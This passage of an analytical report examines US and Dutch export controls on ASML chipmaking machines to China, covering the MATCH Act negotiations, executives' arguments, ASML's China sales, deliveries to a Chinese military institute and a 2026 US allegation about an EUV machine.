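Other opponents object to the likely consequences. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. This assumes that China is not already trying as hard as it can. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would raise memory prices just as American companies need large amounts of memory for AI. That argument should matter more to Congress. Beijing could also retaliate by penalizing ASML for obeying Washington, since a Chinese decree allows it to list foreign companies that help carry out another country's extraterritorial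 rules. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about this.

The bill still advanced. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed to join the defence package. Congress still had to pass the package.

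Faisal also reported that negotiators had kept the 150-day deadline but softened the rule on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. Faisal's account is the only source for this change, and the concession may be smaller than it sounds. Since April, the House text had required a licence for servicing, with the same presumption of refusal as for exports. If the final text keeps that presumption, ASML would still be unable to service the machines in most cases.

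On 7 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington again that week in a last attempt to stop the new restrictions from becoming law.

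## What did the reporting say the controls did to ASML and to China?

Both sides of the MATCH Act dispute rely on claims about what the earlier controls did. ASML's claims go back to an interview that Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, gave NRC on 13 December 2022. English-language accounts name the paper but no reporter. ASML confirmed the quotations were accurate, according to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022).

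### Wennink's argument

A week earlier, news broke that the Dutch government had agreed to join the American controls. Wennink told NRC that ASML had "given up enough", in the translation used by Caixin's *ASML Chief Pushes Back on Chip Gear Export Restrictions to China* (2022). Half of ASML's revenue came from EUV machines, which it could not sell to China. As a result, he said, China accounted for only 15 percent of ASML's sales, compared with 25 percent and sometimes more than 30 percent at American equipment makers.

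These figures are consistent. If half of ASML's revenue came from machines it could not sell in China, China's 15 percent of the total was about 30 percent of the other half, roughly the American share. But China's smaller share does not mean that ASML lost revenue, because it sold its EUV machines elsewhere. It gave up mostly a future market. In 2020 Wennink had said that the undelivered machine would have no financial impact.

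Wennink also thought it contradictory that American companies could sell China advanced chips made with EUV while ASML could not sell it the machines. He was right about many chips, but the American rules of October 2022 had already restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips. It also makes sense to treat the two differently, because Washington can stop future chip shipments, but a lithography machine that has already been sold can keep making chips for years.

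His most interesting claim was that the EUV ban had helped American toolmakers. According to van Gerven's summary of the interview in *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*, SMIC had to rely more on multipatterning without EUV, which takes a lot of advanced deposition and etching equipment, most of it supplied by American firms. This is technically sound, since the extra rounds of patterning add deposition and etching steps.

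Wennink did not mention that by December 2022 the American rules also covered toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese plants, so the advantage he described was already shrinking. He also left out that ASML had benefited too. Chinese demand for its DUV machines rose after the EUV ban, reaching 34 percent of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2022, according to Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*.

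He also addressed the military purpose of the controls. Purely military chips usually use technology that is 10 to 15 years old, he said, and China could still buy the equipment to make them. But military chips' reliance on older technology could also justify controls on older machines, which ASML least wanted. His argument also leaves out AI, where the newest chips matter most.

Wennink was speaking for a company that wanted to keep its Chinese customers. Techzine reported that after he left ASML, he said the company had been in China for over 30 years and had "obligations" there, and that he had tried to prevent restrictions affecting those customers. He had also pressed the Chinese government to act against companies that abused ASML's intellectual property. His interest in keeping those customers doesn't make the figures wrong, but it probably explains why he talked about American etching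 machines and not about ASML's own DUV sales.

### Sales went up

In January 2023 ASML expected its China sales to hold steady that year. Its sales there in 2022 were about €2.16 billion, or 14 percent of the total, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales*. ASML sold more than €6 billion worth of machines in China in 2023, and in early 2024 the country accounted for 49 percent of its machine sales.

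Part of the increase came from a backlog of orders. In ASML's 2023 annual report, which T0@st excerpted on the hardware site TechPowerUp, Wennink said Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years because worldwide demand exceeded supply. In 2023 the timing of other customers' demand shifted, so China could get its machines. This shift also raised China's share, which increases when others buy less, even if China buys no more. The share can vary widely within a year. In 2022 it was 34 percent in the first quarter but 14 percent for the full year.

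Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Asia to remain center of chip industry despite West's push* cites an estimate by the industry group SEMI that China probably spent more on chip equipment in the first half of 2024 than Taiwan, South Korea and the United States combined, as Beijing prepared for tighter controls. SEMI expected the spending to slow through 2027. If so, some of ASML's extra sales in 2023 and 2024 replaced sales it would have made in later years.

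Stockpiling was possible because the 2023 Dutch rules left many machines uncontrolled, and ASML could keep delivering some of the controlled ones until the end of that year. Wennink had partly predicted this, and his prediction held up better than his complaint about sacrifice. He told NRC that Chinese customers were changing their plans and would make more chips with older technology "for which the equipment can still be supplied", according to a Bloomberg text copied on Flickr.

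In the short run, then, the threat of controls probably increased ASML's sales to China. Dutch MPs tended to assume the opposite. After NRC reported in November 2024 that the US Congress was demanding insight into ASML's exports to China, a parliamentary question published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the Dutch lower house, was based on the assumption that American restrictions were reducing the company's revenue. The restrictions may have reduced revenue compared with a world without any controls, in which SMIC could have ordered EUV machines for years, but nobody has measured that effect.

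When Laurens Dassen, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, asked about the economic consequences of the export controls in 2024, foreign trade minister Reinette Klever replied that it was for ASML to explain them. She said she had not looked into the exact effects of granting or refusing individual licences, and that these effects played no part in the decisions (Dassen and Klever (2024), in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*).

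### Do controls create competitors?

ASML's longer-term worry is that China will learn to build the machines it cannot buy. Wennink told Bloomberg in January 2023 that Chinese chipmakers wanted foreign machines because they had to compete with rivals abroad. "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves," he said, according to The Edge Malaysia, adding that this would take time but that they would eventually succeed. Hijink has reported the same fear inside ASML, according to WIRED's 2024 profile of Christophe Fouquet, who succeeded Wennink that year.

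Fouquet was still making the argument in May 2026, when he asked Reuters how long it would take someone left in a desert without food to make a garden. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted him. He also said that the DUV machines ASML sells to China use technology introduced in 2015, "eight generations of chip technology ago".

This argument is stronger for DUV machines than for EUV. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, so it already has a strong reason to develop its own, and stricter DUV controls would add little to it. With DUV, a Chinese toolmaker needs chipmakers willing to try its early, unreliable machines, help fix them and pay for the next version. Few will do that while they can buy from ASML. A ban would leave them no choice, and giving Chinese toolmakers those customers seems a more serious risk than making Beijing more determined.

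But Fouquet also told NRC, in December 2024, that the EUV ban would put China 10 to 15 years behind the West. "That really has an effect," he added, in the machine translation used by Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. So ASML's chief executive thought the control worked, at least for a long time. The estimate also suited ASML, because there is less need for new bans if the existing one holds China back that far.

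It's not clear what the 10 to 15 years measure. Tom's Hardware applied them to SMIC and Huawei compared with Intel, TSMC and Samsung. But SMIC made a chip of the 7 nanometre generation for a Huawei phone in 2023, only five years after TSMC began mass-producing its own, and TSMC also made its first version without EUV. The estimate makes more sense for later generations, since each is harder to make with DUV alone than the last. Tom's Hardware says that SMIC can't match TSMC at a competitive cost even with the best DUV machines.

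China's own toolmakers were much further behind. In 2022 DIGITIMES described Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the main Chinese lithography company, as producing machines for 90 nanometre chips. Two years later both SMEE and Huawei were developing lithography machines, but neither had a commercially viable one, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's article. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

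The prototype makes Fouquet's upper figure seem less plausible. It is weaker evidence that the controls created a competitor, because China might well have tried to build such a machine anyway. A prototype also has to become a machine that prints wafers reliably every day, which takes more than a light source.

Dassen raised a different drawback with Klever. He argued that lithography is one of the few technologies, perhaps the only one, for which China depends on Europe. If the controls pushed China to make its own machines, he said, Europe would lose something it could trade for access to technologies in which China leads. Klever answered only that she noted his view and that export control is not an export ban. It would be hard for her to say more, because her rules officially single out no country, so she could not openly offer China licences in return for something else.

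### Did the Netherlands act too late?

Dilan Yesilgöz, who led Rutte's party into the November 2023 election, thought the controls came too late. "It was probably better if we had taken them before," she told Bloomberg in an interview that Air Freight News reposted as *ASML China export curbs came too late, Dutch PM frontrunner says*. She said Europe had been naive about its security and the Netherlands should have worked with Washington sooner. Some politicians in the governing coalition disagreed, including Mustafa Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat MP who once worked for ASML. He objected to an ally changing the rules unilaterally during a contest over competitiveness.

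The Huawei phone was the main evidence for Yesilgöz's view. Bloomberg revealed in October 2023 that SMIC had used ASML equipment to make the phone's processor. But the phone had gone on sale in August, days before the Dutch DUV controls took effect, so the controls could not have stopped SMIC from making that chip.

But earlier controls might not have stopped it either. Bloomberg reported that SMIC had used one of ASML's older machines, and the 2023 Dutch rule covered only the newer immersion models. The Netherlands would have needed a rule that was both earlier and broader. Klever conceded something close to this in October 2024, when she told Dassen that the government had extended the licence requirement to older machines because it now better understood their importance for advanced chips with military uses.

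Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, argues in *ASML deserved better* that Bloomberg missed the real story. She writes that SMIC made the chip on older ASML machines with the help of highly advanced American etching technology, and that a headline about American technology would have been just as accurate. She adds that the Dutch financial daily FD copied part of Bloomberg's article almost word for word when the government still had to decide how to respond to Washington's new rules.

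This supports what Wennink had told NRC ten months earlier. Dassen also put it to Klever that American firms could keep exporting advanced etching machines until October 2022, and that Washington restricted those exports only after Dutch companies insisted on a level playing field. Klever declined to discuss talks with foreign partners. If Dassen is right, Washington spent three years blocking the Dutch machine while American companies sold China the tools to work around the block. That makes the American policy look inconsistent, or commercially convenient, but SMIC still needed the ASML machines as well as the etching machines.

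### Parts for a military institute

On 9 December 2025 the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied an essential component to a Chinese military research institute in 2024. The institute, the 24th of the state defence group CETC, says in its brochures that it has China's only national laboratory for military chips, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. Nieuwsuur also found that ASML had delivered a DUV machine on 5 February 2024 to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, which studies quantum sensing, an extremely precise form of measurement that could help detect submarines. Nieuwsuur's list also included three chipmakers, one of them a subsidiary of SMIC.

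The component was for adjusting a chip machine and needed no export licence. In written answers that Nieuwsuur (2025) published, the foreign ministry explained that this was because the Dutch controls have since 2023 covered parts, software and technology for servicing the restricted machines, but not simpler parts that a buyer can easily get elsewhere. The ministry agreed that a machine might not run without such a part, but it controls parts according to how hard they are to replace.

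European law has a more surprising gap. The dual-use regulation requires exporters to notify the authorities if they know that goods on no control list are meant for military use and the destination is under an arms embargo. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but only as a political declaration. The rule applies only to embargoes imposed by a formal decision of the EU Council or the OSCE, or by a binding UN resolution. The ministry therefore concluded that exporters to China don't have to report suspected military use, unless it involves weapons of mass destruction. It said many do so anyway.

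The same ministry had called deliveries to China's defence industry "undesirable" for several reasons. ASML told Nieuwsuur that the items were older, generic parts and materials. It also said that a supplier can't judge which Chinese chipmakers should fall under export controls, because national security is a matter for governments. Both answers are reasonable, but neither the ministry nor ASML was responsible for deciding whether this institute should get this part.

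Van der Lugt called Nieuwsuur's report "recklessly thin". It did not say which part ASML had delivered or for which machine, and relied on four anonymous experts for the claim that the part was crucial. She also argued that quantum sensors use old chip technology, that ASML has contracts to honour, and that customers can often find parts second-hand. Judith Huismans of RAND Europe had suggested broad restrictions on parts, but van der Lugt thought the Dutch government lacked the staff and expertise to carry them out.

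Her criticism of the technical detail is fair. In its questions to the ministry, Nieuwsuur stated that DUV machines are controlled and that the ministry must therefore have licensed the one for the quantum academy. The Netherlands controls only some immersion models, and it controlled fewer in February 2024. Nieuwsuur seems to have noticed this, because Techzine's summary of the report says that Nieuwsuur could not determine the type of machine or whether ASML needed permission.

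Van der Lugt is less convincing when she says that the deliveries raise only a business question. The ministry considers such customers undesirable, and even an old, generic part can keep a military laboratory's machine running. If the institute could have bought the part elsewhere, a control would have achieved little, but that doesn't settle whether ASML should have supplied it.

Fouquet gave NRC a general answer to this in the December 2024 interview. He wanted ASML to keep servicing machines in China so that Chinese companies would not maintain them on their own and perhaps leak sensitive information, according to TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag* (2024), which relied on a Taiwanese newspaper's account. This reasoning works for a chip factory that ASML's engineers visit, but it is harder to apply to a military institute that receives a single part.

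### The allegation of June 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a much more serious accusation. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. The company replied, "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China," and said the same of any part specially designed for one. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) also reports ASML's argument that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so moving one unnoticed would be close to impossible, let alone running it without ASML knowing.

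Washington has published no evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any, and anonymous officials who accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment said the information was too sensitive to share. ASML can't easily prove that no EUV machine is in China. Its denial is strong on a complete, working machine, for the reasons it gives, but weaker on components, which are small and can pass through several owners after ASML sells them. A Chinese prototype would also be an EUV machine operating in China that ASML had not exported.

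Michiel Hoogeveen, the JA21 MP, asked the Dutch government whether the Americans had shared any proof. Sjoerdsma (2026) answered in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the authorities act when there is reason for enforcement, and that at present there was none. He would not say whether Washington had provided information, but agreed that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls. A week earlier, the foreign ministry's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), an internal note advising him to approve the answers, had been blunter, describing the contents of the Bloomberg article as "geruchten" (rumours).
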